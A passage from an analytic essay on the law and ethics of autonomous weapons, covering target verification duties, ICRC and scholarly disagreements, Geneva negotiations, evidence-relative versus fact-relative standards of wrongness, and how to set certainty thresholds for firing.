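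Wood imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which match its target profile, so it may strike a few of them. In his view, this does not make the weapon unlawful, nor does it automatically make the attack unlawful. Destroying the enemy's armour may be militarily critical, the weapon may be the most discriminating one available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the military advantage.

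The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 argument was about people, while Wood's strongest examples are machines that look for other machines. Both sides accept that some weapons are too indiscriminate for any use. Wood disagrees more directly with the ICRC, whose position paper describes nearly the same case as his but reaches the opposite conclusion. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. It does not allow those strikes to be weighed against the military advantage.

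Under the ICRC's test, both launches in the earlier example would be unlawful, because the commander expects each to hit buses. Under Wood's test, the launch near the front might be lawful, because the munition would mark 99 armoured vehicles and 5 buses. The launch in the town would be very hard to defend, because two thirds of the marked objects would be buses.

Whether the proportionality rule covers a mistaken strike depends largely on what counts as "the attack". Proportionality concerns *incidental* harm, such as damage to a house beside a tank. If a weapon searching for armoured vehicles hits a bus, the harm is incidental only if the whole search counts as one attack. If every strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, then the strike on the bus had no military objective, and there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm. The protocol defines attacks only as acts of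 violence against the adversary, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on where an attack begins and ends.

Both positions have problems. Wood's balancing would let a commander accept more mistaken strikes on civilian vehicles as the expected military advantage grew. The ICRC's example, taken literally, is too broad. Commanders of any large air campaign can reasonably expect their pilots to misidentify something eventually, and states do not regard every sortie as indiscriminate for that reason. The ICRC would need to say how likely a mistaken strike must be for an attack to count as indiscriminate. It avoids this difficulty by recommending that states allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

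Wood's argument also requires the weapon to be reliable, because then its errors are fairly predictable. Shaya's tests show that this requirement is hard to meet, because accuracy collapsed when only the surroundings changed. The ICRC considers a launch indiscriminate if the commander does not know whether farm machinery or lorries would trigger the munition in the district where it will fly. It holds this for that reason alone, and compares such a launch to firing blind. Wood's balancing cannot justify the launch either, since the commander has no estimate of civilian harm to weigh.

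The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and it considers weapons that keep learning after launch especially suspect. A camera-guided munition that uses machine learning could avoid this classification if its software is fixed and its error rates are well measured, but the ICRC would still allow it to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Utility trucks that soldiers have taken over are not military by nature, and a target profile for them would also match the trucks of fleeing civilians.

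### Who must verify, and when?

At the protocol's drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria thought that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry out the precautions. The prevailing view today is that the duty extends further. The British manual applies it to anyone with some discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The duty falls on people, not software. With an ordinary weapon, a person checks a particular target before attacking it, but an autonomous weapon finds its particular target when no person is checking.

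The ICRC argues that the law addresses human beings, so they must decide whether an attack is lawful. Since people do not intervene after an autonomous weapon is activated, they must decide beforehand. On this view, each attack begins at activation, much as several rules on attacks already apply when soldiers lay a mine. The user must assess every strike that could occur throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is realistic only if the user strictly limits the types of target, the area and the duration, so the ICRC wants such limits in a treaty.

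Sari argues that verification cannot work this way. He begins by dividing it into four elements:

- *gathering information* about the possible target and its surroundings;
- *assessing the reliability* of that information;
- *legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether something of that description is a military objective;
- *individuation*, which means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other three steps were about.

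He then argues that the duty applies to the particular person or object that the attacker is going to strike. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and he finds the same focus in the drafts, national manuals and the Strugar and Milošević judgments. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

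The duty to verify a target continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete verification, because the intelligence can go out of date. NATO doctrine places positive identification immediately before the strike for the same reason.

When a user activates an autonomous weapon, nobody has yet selected a particular object to attack. The user can gather information and define a lawful category of targets, but cannot yet single out a particular object. That last step has to come later, and a weapon that selects its own targets performs it.

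Sari tests this on two configurations. One is based on the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars. It flies to a set area, circles, and compares any signal it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off. The other is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a particular target, and the manufacturer has described automatic selection of a secondary target only as a possible addition. Sari therefore imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery and chooses among what it finds.

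| Element | Harpy type | Camera-guided type |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the library of signals; the weapon listens for signals in its area | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon tests each signal | People set the required certainty; the weapon classifies each object by learned features |
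| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon can alter its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms a hostile signal and strikes at once | The weapon ranks the matching objects, picks one and tracks it until impact |

Both the Harpy and a camera-guided weapon select the individual target themselves, but the camera-guided weapon can make many more mistakes. The Harpy detects the feature that defines the legal category, since a hostile air-defence radar is a military objective and the signal comes from the radar itself. The camera relies on indirect evidence such as shape and heat, which a large piece of farm equipment may share with a self-propelled gun. The munition over the farmland is camera-guided. The weapon must also keep track of the right vehicle as it approaches, which adds another chance of error. If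 the software can also revise its target profiles during the mission, it begins to change the category of targets that people approved.

Other legal duties also have to wait until the target is identified. For example, nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders around a tank before knowing which tank the weapon will hit and where it is. Sari sees three ways to handle this, each with drawbacks. The weapon can send its information back to a person, which takes time and a working link. Software can judge proportionality, but few experts think current systems are capable of this. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which limits its military use and is difficult to extend to every civilian building or car nearby.

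Sari's analysis creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make the legal determinations, and one of those determinations is impossible before the weapon has found its target, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. The alternative, which Sari chooses, is that the law allows a machine to make some of the determinations. Article 57 specifies who bears the duty, and in his view it leaves those people free to choose their instruments.

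The ICRC could reply that assessing targets in advance is enough in one kind of case. If every object that could trigger the weapon in a given area is a military objective, the user has in effect verified all of them, and it does not matter which one the weapon selects. A commander might be able to establish this for a Harpy over a stretch of front where only the enemy operates air-defence radars. It is much harder to establish for a camera-guided munition over villages, where a bus can turn into the road an hour after launch. Advance assessment therefore works mainly in the closed, simple settings to which the ICRC would confine these weapons anyway. In other settings, Sari's argument about timing is stronger.

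Sari's case for delegation is less secure. Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, argues that rules with words such as "doubt" were written with human thought in mind. Sari answers that a weapon gives effect to the doubt rule if it withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, whether or not anything in it feels doubt. That seems right, but only if the confidence score reflects how reliable the weapon's identifications are, which it did not in the US Air Force's overconfident program. For such a system, people have to assess reliability themselves by testing the software under the conditions in which they will use it.

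Sari accepts that machines must meet the same requirements as people. He adds that "everything feasible" includes a human check wherever one is feasible and would increase confidence, other things being equal. If the munition's radio link works and an operator could recognise the bus, the operator should look. He would allow a weapon to perform all four elements only if it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Jamming may make a human check impossible at the moment of attack, but if the commander expected it, the decision to launch the weapon anyway is open to review.

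### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as the talks went on. The version of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, excludes weapons for which people determine the "specific target or group of targets". This puts the boundary at the selection of the particular object, as Sari's own analysis does.

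The June text also requires users to operate these weapons in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. It calls for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that the last phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out every part of it. The draft does not specify which elements of verification a weapon may perform, so both Sari and the ICRC can claim support from it.

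According to a UN (2026) transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The report contains elements for a future instrument but does not decide whether that instrument will be binding. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. The ICRC had called the August draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

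The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

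A brigade that launches a munition before 2028 has to work with the existing rules, whatever the experts produce by then. For states that have joined Additional Protocol I, these rules include a presumption of civilian status, which applies at an unspecified level of doubt. They also include a duty to verify targets, part of which still has to be carried out after the munition is launched.

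## Should the rule say what is right given the facts, or what to do given the evidence?

A brigade can meet all of these legal duties and still destroy a bus, such as the one with steel plates along its sides. That strike broke the rule "attack only enemy armoured vehicles" but complied with the rule "attack only above 0.90". Two officers could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the strike was wrong, because one judges it by what the vehicle was and the other by what the evidence showed.

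### Three senses of "wrong"

The British philosopher Derek Parfit separated these judgements by defining three senses of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out:

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew every morally relevant fact.
- An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's own beliefs about the facts were true.
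- An act is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent believed what the available evidence strongly supports, and that those beliefs were true.

The strike on the plated bus was wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If a report on the commander's desk had warned that a local company had bolted steel plates to its buses, and he had never read it, the strike would also have been wrong in the evidence-relative sense. It would still not have been wrong in the belief-relative sense, because he would still have believed the vehicle was military. Parfit wanted to keep all three senses, because people who use only some of them "may needlessly disagree".

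The belief-relative sense is the least useful for rules of engagement because it would excuse the commander who left the report unread, which the Rendulic rule already forbids. That leaves a fact-relative standard and an action-guiding rule. Under a fact-relative standard, which is an ideal-case standard, what is right depends on the true facts, whether or not the attacker can know them. An attacker can follow an action-guiding rule using only the information available at the time of the decision, so its conditions have to refer to evidence.

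### The miners

An attacker who is unsure of the facts should sometimes choose an act other than the one most likely to be right given the facts, so an action-guiding rule is more than a rough version of the ideal-case standard. A philosophical example that Donald Regan described in 1980, and that Parfit later made famous, shows why.

In Kolodny and MacFarlane's (2010) version in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between both shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

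Given the facts, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft holds the miners. Blocking neither is certainly not the best act, because one miner dies whom they could have saved. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. Almost everyone agrees they should block neither. Under a rule of doing whatever is most likely to be best given the facts, they would block a shaft, since that has a 50 per cent chance of being best and blocking neither has no chance.

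Frank Jackson made the same point in 1991 with the example of a doctor who can prescribe one of three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

Given what they know, the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. One objection is that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that this argument fails because what someone ought to do depends on a body of information, and "if the miners are in A" adds information the rescuers do not have.

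### The launcher and the ambulance

A munition with one warhead can face a choice with the same structure. Two vehicles of similar size stand under trees at opposite ends of a wood. One is a rocket launcher and the other is an ambulance with six people on board, but the evidence does not favour either vehicle being the launcher. If the munition holds fire, the launcher will kill two people before ground troops can reach it. If it hits the launcher, those two people live. If it hits the ambulance, the six people in it die and the launcher still kills the other two. The figures below are invented, and they leave out the launcher's crew, who are lawful targets.

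| Choice | Deaths if the launcher is on the left | Deaths if the launcher is on the right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike left | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Strike right | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hold fire | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Holding fire is certainly not the best choice given the facts, since destroying the launcher would save two people, but it is still the right choice given the evidence. An officer makes the same mistake as in the miners case by reasoning that one of the vehicles is a launcher, that the brigade ought to destroy the launcher whichever vehicle it is, and that the brigade therefore ought to fire.

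Unlike the rescuers, who have to choose before the water arrives, a munition that holds fire may still be able to circle or contact an operator. The law also never obliges a force to attack, so a munition that always held fire would comply fully with "attack only launchers". That rule limits what the munition may hit but doesn't specify when it should fire. The reason to fire comes from the mission and the need to protect the people the launcher threatens.

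A more important difference is that a wrong guess about the vehicles kills people, while a wrong guess about the shafts fails to save them. Suppose the launcher would kill 20 people instead of two. Holding fire would then lead to 20 deaths, and striking either vehicle would lead to 13 on average. If only the number of deaths mattered, it would be better to pick a vehicle at random and strike it. Even Norway's test would rule this out, because neither vehicle is more likely than not to be the launcher. Many moral philosophers would also reject it. In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar defends the view that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to aid them.

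So an evidence-relative rule does not have to minimise expected deaths. Lazar aims to develop a theory of decisions under uncertainty for people who reject that kind of adding up. Software engineers usually start from standard decision theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. If those values include only lives saved and lost, a munition programmed this way would fire at one of the two vehicles. Lazar warns that without an alternative, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", meaning they will judge acts only by their outcomes. Simpson and Müller (2016) also avoid adding up lives when they argue, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, that autonomous weapons can be permissible.

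### Why the firing rule must refer to evidence

The argument for action-guiding rules has three premises:

1. A rule can guide an action only if whoever or whatever follows it can check the rule's condition when acting.
2. At the moment of firing, an autonomous weapon can check only its sensor data and the information stored in it.
3. Whether a person is a combatant is not part of that data. The data are only evidence about it.

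It follows that "attack only combatants" cannot itself be the weapon's firing rule.

The first premise is too strong as stated. People follow rules whose conditions they cannot check with certainty. A shopper told to buy only fresh fish looks at the eyes, smells the fish and decides, and a soldier told to attack only combatants does something similar. But the soldier can follow that order because he decides for himself what counts as a good enough sign that someone is a combatant, often without being able to say how.

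In software, someone has to write that step. A programmer can name a function "is_combatant", but the function has to compute its answer from pixels, heat readings or radio signals. The conditions under which it returns "yes" are the weapon's actual firing rule. So the argument works with a weaker first premise: a *machine* can follow a rule only if somebody has stated the rule's conditions in terms of data the machine has.

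Contact with an operator may greatly improve the evidence, but it does not change this, because the operator also has only images and reports to go on.

*Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Joseph Chapa, 2022) describes a similar criticism of theories that judge soldiers by the true facts. If the proportionality of an attack depends on information a commander cannot have, telling commanders not to make disproportionate attacks gives them no guidance. At most, the principle can explain afterwards what was good or bad about the result.

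Philosophers disagree about how much guidance a moral theory must provide. Lazar thinks it should rank a person's options in light of how they appeared at the time, but does not need to supply a formula that people can apply in the field. Good procedures also require practical wisdom and experience, which he says philosophers are not known for. A weapon does need a formula, and Lazar thinks machines could use some criteria too complicated for people, since they can process more information within a narrow field and do not panic. This advantage depends on the weapon having reliable probabilities, which the overconfident program tested by the US Air Force did not produce.

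### Smith's two levels

In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Holly Smith separates two problems that people face when they lack the information to apply a moral theory correctly. In the problem of error, an agent has a false belief, so applying a correct principle leads to the wrong act. In the problem of uncertainty, an agent doesn't know which act the principle requires, and so can't apply it. A munition that scores a bus at 0.97 for "armoured vehicle" has the problem of error, and one that scores it at 0.50 has the problem of uncertainty.

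Smith considers three responses. The *pragmatic* response is to change the moral theory until people can use it. The *austere* response is to keep the theory unchanged and deny that being hard to use counts against it. The *hybrid* response is to keep the theory as an account of what is right and add a second level of rules for making decisions.

Smith prefers the austere response to the problem of error. According to the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that no plausible theory could be usable enough to satisfy the pragmatic response. She also argues that a second level would not solve this problem, because people can rarely work out which decision rules would best make up for their own mistakes. She adopts the hybrid response to the problem of uncertainty. Her chapter *The Problems of Ignorance and Uncertainty* combines the two responses in a single two-level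 system.

This fits autonomous weapons well. At the upper level, only lawful targets may be attacked, and this remains true when the weapon cannot identify the object in view. The lower level covers what the weapon should do with a score of 0.71. Weapon designers also have an advantage over the people Smith mostly has in mind. A person who holds a false belief usually can't estimate how often such beliefs are false, but testers can run the software on thousands of vehicles whose identity they know and count how many buses score above 0.90. That turns part of the problem of error into a problem of uncertainty. The weapon still cannot detect that it has misidentified a particular bus, but its designers can allow for how often such mistakes happen, provided that the tests match the conditions in the field.

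Smith thinks agents need more than one decision rule. In *The Hybrid Solution to the Problems of Error and Uncertainty*, she rejects several popular candidates, including "maximize expected value" and "perform the act most likely to be obligatory", partly because they require more beliefs than many people have. The miners case is another reason to reject the second. In *Multiple-Rule Hybrid Solutions to the Problems of Error and Uncertainty*, she proposes a ranked list of rules, from which agents use the highest one they can. A weapon's list might start with a rule that uses probabilities and stakes, and end with an order to hold fire when the weapon has neither.

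Clarke-Doane (2021) objects in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that no moral theory is usable by everyone in the sense that matters most for action. Even people who know what morality requires, he argues, still have to settle what to *do*. Software does not deliberate this way once someone has installed its rules, so the difficulty arises earlier, for the people who choose those rules.

### What the ideal-case standard is still for

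A force still needs the ideal-case standard even if the weapon's own rule refers only to evidence, because without that standard it couldn't tell whether the rule was any good. A munition told to attack when its confidence is above 0.90 could follow the rule perfectly and hit only buses. To choose between that rule and one that requires two separate sensors, the brigade has to compare how many armoured vehicles and how many buses each would hit, and those numbers depend on what the vehicles actually are.

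Designers also need the ideal-case standard before there is a weapon to test. They train a classifier on labeled images, and the labels should record what each vehicle was, not what it looked like. The people who made the MSTAR radar images knew which vehicle each image showed. If annotators guess from blurred drone footage, the software learns to reproduce their guesses, and a test that uses the same labels will mark the software correct when it repeats an annotator's mistake. Testers also need the standard to count false alarms, because a false alarm is by definition a mistake about the facts.

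Testing judgement also requires a standard. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of the targeting decisions of large language models, first specifies the legal norms it uses to evaluate them. Without such a standard, testers could count a model's attacks but could not identify which ones it should not have made.

Investigators also need to know the facts. In August 1998, President Clinton authorised cruise missile strikes on a supposed meeting of al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan and on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials suspected of developing nerve gas. Osama bin Laden was not at the meeting place, and Chapa reports considerable debate about whether the factory made chemical weapons. What the factory produced bears on whether its owner and workers suffered an injustice, while what the intelligence showed at the time bears on whether to blame those who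 ordered the strike. Chapa therefore recommends the evidence-relative sense for judging an agent's character or blameworthiness, and the fact-relative sense for judging how an attack distributed its harms and benefits.

However, good results can come from luck. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building that is a lawful target when a surveillance feed shows civilians walking past it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are outside. The soldier's belief that civilians are there is correct, and the feed has been reliable in the past, but it would have shown the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that a belief is knowledge only if it *tracks* the truth, meaning that the person would not have held it if it had been false.

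The network that Shaya trained on images of the ground around military vehicles fails Nozick's condition. It often gave the right label, but it would have given the same label if someone had swapped the vehicle and left the ground alone. Testers cannot detect this by only counting correct answers, and would have to replace the tank with a bus and see whether the label changes.

### Does a mistaken killing wrong anyone?

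Critics of evidence-relative rules worry about the people on the plated bus. Under such a rule, the attack was permissible if the evidence supported it. It can then seem to follow that the attack wronged nobody, and that the passengers' families have no more grounds for complaint than if lightning had struck the bus.

That does not follow. The kind of ethics Lazar defends holds that an act can wrong someone even when the agent acted permissibly, and that this calls for a response such as an apology or reparation. The passengers had done nothing to give up their right not to be attacked, so they still had it even if the commander acted reasonably on his evidence. Whether he acted reasonably does affect whether to punish him.

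The reply is stronger when the weapon has a known error rate. A commander who expects a munition to hit five buses has chosen to impose that risk on the people who ride them. Even if the choice was justified, they were the ones harmed, and it would be strange to treat the deaths as an accident for which nobody owes anything. But the reply requires somebody to find out what the weapon hit. If the force records every strike above the 0.90 threshold as a destroyed armoured vehicle, the families will never receive an apology.

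### Poor sensors and the duty to get better evidence

Another objection to counting only the available evidence is that a force can then make its strikes easier to justify by buying cheaper sensors. Two munitions might fly over the same bus. One has only a heat sensor and detects a long warm box that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle. The other also has a colour camera, which shows yellow paint and a row of windows, so only the first munition's evidence supports an attack.

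A less informative sensor usually produces less certainty, so if its scores are well calibrated, they will fall below the munition's firing threshold more often, and the munition will hold fire. But some buses will still score above the threshold because the sensor cannot detect the features that would show they are buses, and the force can then excuse each strike by citing the evidence it had.

The remedy is to judge the force on how it got that evidence. Chapa explains why with the example of a commander who can reach the same objective by two courses of action. The evidence indicates that course A will kill ten civilians and course B will kill a hundred, and the objective is important enough to justify ten deaths but not a hundred. He chooses A. For reasons he could not have foreseen, A kills a hundred, and B would have killed ten. His choice was permissible in the evidence-relative sense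 but not in the fact-relative sense.

Chapa argues that the two kinds of judgement are connected, because with better evidence the commander would have chosen B, and 90 more people would have lived. Military institutions therefore have a duty to improve the evidence available to commanders, both by improving the software and by training commanders to recognise when it is likely to fail.

The history of bombing shows how this duty raises the standard over time. When 47 American B-29 bombers attacked the steel works at Yawata, Japan, in the summer of 1944, one of the 376 bombs they dropped hit the target area. According to Chapa, half of American bombs in the Second World War fell within roughly 1,200 feet of their target, while half of the laser-guided bombs used in the war in South-East Asia fell within 25 feet. A commander who has guided bombs available but drops unguided ones on a town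 cannot defend the result by saying that they fell as close as anyone could expect of unguided bombs.

This duty must have limits, or no force could attack until it had perfect sensors. The law requires only what is feasible, but that leaves open how much a poorer army must spend before its ignorance becomes an excuse. The answer is clearer when a weapon loses evidence during a mission, because losing contact should not make an attack easier to justify. Devitt describes a drone that normally relies on its own visual classification, a human operator and separate intelligence. If jamming cuts off the last two, the drone's camera may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw.

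### When the stand-in replaces the standard

A machine's rule has to use things the machine can measure. It uses a score as a proxy for whether an object is an armoured vehicle, and it may use carrying a rifle as a proxy for being a fighter. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* uses the Non-combatant Casualty Value, a measure from American military practice that sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A numerical threshold makes behaviour testable, but planners can come to treat it as an allowance and stop asking whether four expected deaths are too many when the limit is five.

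Stand-ins also fail when the enemy learns about them. If enemy troops know the munition ignores vehicles with rows of windows, they will travel by bus. Designers may respond by adding buses with certain features to the target profile, and some of those buses will be carrying schoolchildren.

Even an accurate stand-in for a legal category can leave out what matters. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served on a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, though an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so. Better recognition of people who help the enemy would not solve this problem, because a weapon could correctly identify the girl as helping the Taliban and still shoot her.

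A force can limit this drift by regularly checking its stand-ins against the facts and changing them when they fail. In peacetime, this mostly takes money. In war, often nobody can inspect the wreck, and the only record of what the weapon hit may be its own classification. A force that relies on that record will count every strike as correct, even when the weapon misidentified its target. The duty to investigate strikes is therefore owed to the victims and is also part of what keeps an evidence-relative rule working.

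### Rules that assume an ideal war

"Ideal" has another meaning in this debate. Some rules assume ideal *conditions*, such as soldiers who wear uniforms and carry their arms openly, ambulances that carry only the wounded, and an enemy who obeys the law. Whether a rule assumes such conditions is separate from whether it refers to facts or to evidence. "Attack only people in enemy uniform who are carrying weapons" refers to things a camera can detect, so it may guide action, but it is useless against fighters in civilian clothes. "Attack only lawful targets" refers to the facts and holds however badly the enemy behaves.

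Arguments from ideal conditions can still be valid for a limited purpose. Jack Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, imagines a war in which autonomous weapons replace every soldier, states have agreed to fight inside a zone with no civilians, and both sides accept the result, so nobody dies. He argues that this war would be permissible, so any theory on which autonomous weapons are always wrong must be mistaken, whether it is based on responsibility, respect for the enemy or a machine's inability to act for reasons.

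Madock says he is not arguing for actually using the weapons, and his example could not support such an argument. The zone in his example contains nothing civilian, so the weapons cannot mistake anything civilian for a target. The example therefore doesn't help a commander decide whether to launch when there are villages in the search area.

Training data can introduce a subtler version of this mistake. If every armoured vehicle in the images is painted green and every ambulance has a clean red cross, the designers have built the assumption of an orderly war into the software without writing it as a rule. In an actual war, mud may cover the cross, or an enemy may paint one on a troop carrier. Such abuse is unlawful, but the rule still has to specify what the weapon should do when it is possible. A weapon that treated every red cross as a trick would kill the wounded. Treating every one as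 genuine will sometimes protect enemy troops, but the law accepts that risk when there is doubt.

### Deep morality and the laws of war

The philosopher Jeff McMahan draws a related distinction between what he calls the deep morality of war and its laws. He holds that morality is the same in war and in peace. Someone who wrongfully attacks another person loses the right not to be harmed in defence, but the victim doesn't lose any right by fighting back. A soldier defending his country against unjust aggression has therefore done nothing to lose his right to life, and the aggressor's soldiers wrong him if they kill him. The law of armed conflict, by contrast, gives soldiers on both sides the same permissions.

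McMahan, in *Laws of War*, argues that the law should differ from morality in this way, at least for now, mainly because soldiers find it hard to determine whether their war is just, and most believe that it is. If the law gave extra permissions to the just side, both sides would use them. He thinks, for example, that it could occasionally be morally permissible to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war. But a law permitting this would be disastrous, because unjust forces would claim the permission too and just forces would use it too often.

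McMahan's gap between deep morality and law resembles the gap between an ideal-case standard and an action-guiding rule, since in both cases people cannot reliably apply the deeper standard. But McMahan's gap also arises because he expects people to *abuse* permissions, which is a reason for stricter laws even where the facts are clear. And his deep morality does not itself require anyone to ignore evidence. A soldier with good reason to believe that his war is unjust acts wrongly relative to his evidence by fighting in it, although the law of armed conflict does not prohibit him from fighting.

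Several writers deny that the gap is as wide as McMahan thinks. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that all soldiers lose their right to life simply by fighting, so the law is morally right to give both sides the same permissions. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds this argument weak, because posing a threat for a very good reason does not seem enough to lose that right. But he thinks philosophers should look for a better moral defence of civilian immunity, since McMahan's approach could make many civilians permissible targets if they contribute to an unjust war. He says equal treatment of soldiers already has a practical justification, because soldiers on each side believe their own cause is just.

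Adil Haque, who criticised the old American manual, argues that the law has authority because soldiers do better at meeting their moral duties by following it than by judging each case themselves. He also argues that the law only refrains from prohibiting soldiers from fighting in an unjust war and protects them from prosecution by foreign states, without authorising them to kill. Finlay (2019), in *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, replies that this overlooks the soldiers' own states, which usually place them under a legal obligation to fight. Because international law lets states do this, Finlay argues, the law as a whole does permit soldiers to kill in unjust wars. He concludes that soldiers need moral guidance from outside the law so that they know when to refuse.

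Haque's argument applies more easily to autonomous weapons than Finlay's does. Nobody has a good reason to let a munition set aside the law because of its own moral assessment, so following legal rules is the best it can do. But if Finlay is right, following the rules leaves out a task that the munition cannot perform.

Machines might narrow part of the gap between law and morality. They can apply complicated rules without fear or anger, and better sensors could give them more information about what is in front of them. But they would do little about the ignorance McMahan considers most important, which is ignorance of whether a war is just, because no sensor can detect that. The weapon's owner would have to make that judgement, and the owners on both sides would judge their own war to be just. McMahan hopes that an impartial international court might one day rule on wars during the fighting.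 Programmers could make weapons obey such a ruling, but the government that the court ruled against would control the programmers.

McMahan also wants armies to train soldiers in moral judgement, in the hope that fewer will fight in unjust wars. A government that fights with autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers to agree to fight, and only the people who build, program and launch the weapons can refuse.

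## How certain must an attacker be?

A firing rule based on evidence must specify how much evidence is enough. For a munition, that means a certainty threshold, the minimum probability that a target is lawful required for the munition to attack. The law gives no figure. The simplest way to derive one is to compare the good of hitting a lawful target with the harm of hitting a civilian one.

### The threshold formula

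Let p be the probability that the vehicle under the trees is a lawful target, B the good of hitting it if it is lawful, and C the harm of hitting it if it is civilian. An attack has an expected good of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. It is 0.90 if C is nine times B, 0.95 if C is nineteen times B, and 0.99 if C is ninety-nine times B.

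The formula can also be used to work out the values implied by a threshold. A brigade that sets the threshold at 0.90 is treating the harm of striking a bus as at most nine times the benefit of striking an armoured vehicle, even if nobody there has thought of it that way. Near the top of the scale, small changes in the threshold reflect large differences in values. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 means giving civilian harm about five times as much weight.

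Holding fire is assigned a value of zero, so B has to include the harm that destroying the enemy vehicle would prevent. If the vehicle is about to shell a village, B is larger and the threshold is lower.

### What the formula leaves out

An attack may hurt bystanders even if the target is lawful. If it does them harm D whether or not the vehicle is a lawful target, the condition becomes p > (C + D) / (B + C). With C at nine times B and D at half of B, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If D is as large as B, even certainty that the target is lawful does not meet the condition. This condition is stricter than the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids only excessive harm.

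The formula also compares attacking now with never attacking, although the munition may be able to look again. If p is 0.92, B is 1 and C is 9, attacking at once has an expected value of 0.92 − 0.72, or 0.20. Suppose a separate sensor would confirm 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of civilian ones. Waiting for it and attacking only on confirmation has an expected value of 0.83 − 0.07, or about 0.76. Although p is above the threshold for attacking, waiting is still better unless there is roughly a three in four chance that the vehicle will escape first.

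The formula also does not distinguish between sources of p. If 95 of every 100 vehicles in a sector are armoured, a munition with a broken camera could attack the first warm engine it detected, and its target would be armoured 95 per cent of the time. It would meet a threshold of 0.90 without any evidence that this particular vehicle was armoured. The judges in the Milošević appeal required attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants case by case, so they would probably not have accepted this.

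Finally, nobody has a common unit for the value of destroying an armoured vehicle and the harm of killing bus passengers. The brigade also gets the benefit of correct strikes, while the passengers bear the harm of mistaken ones. If a big enough gain can always outweigh their deaths, their right not to be attacked gives them little protection.

### Schmitt and Schauss's framework

A fuller version of the same comparison comes from two lawyers who have taught the law of armed conflict to American and allied forces. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose that an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when

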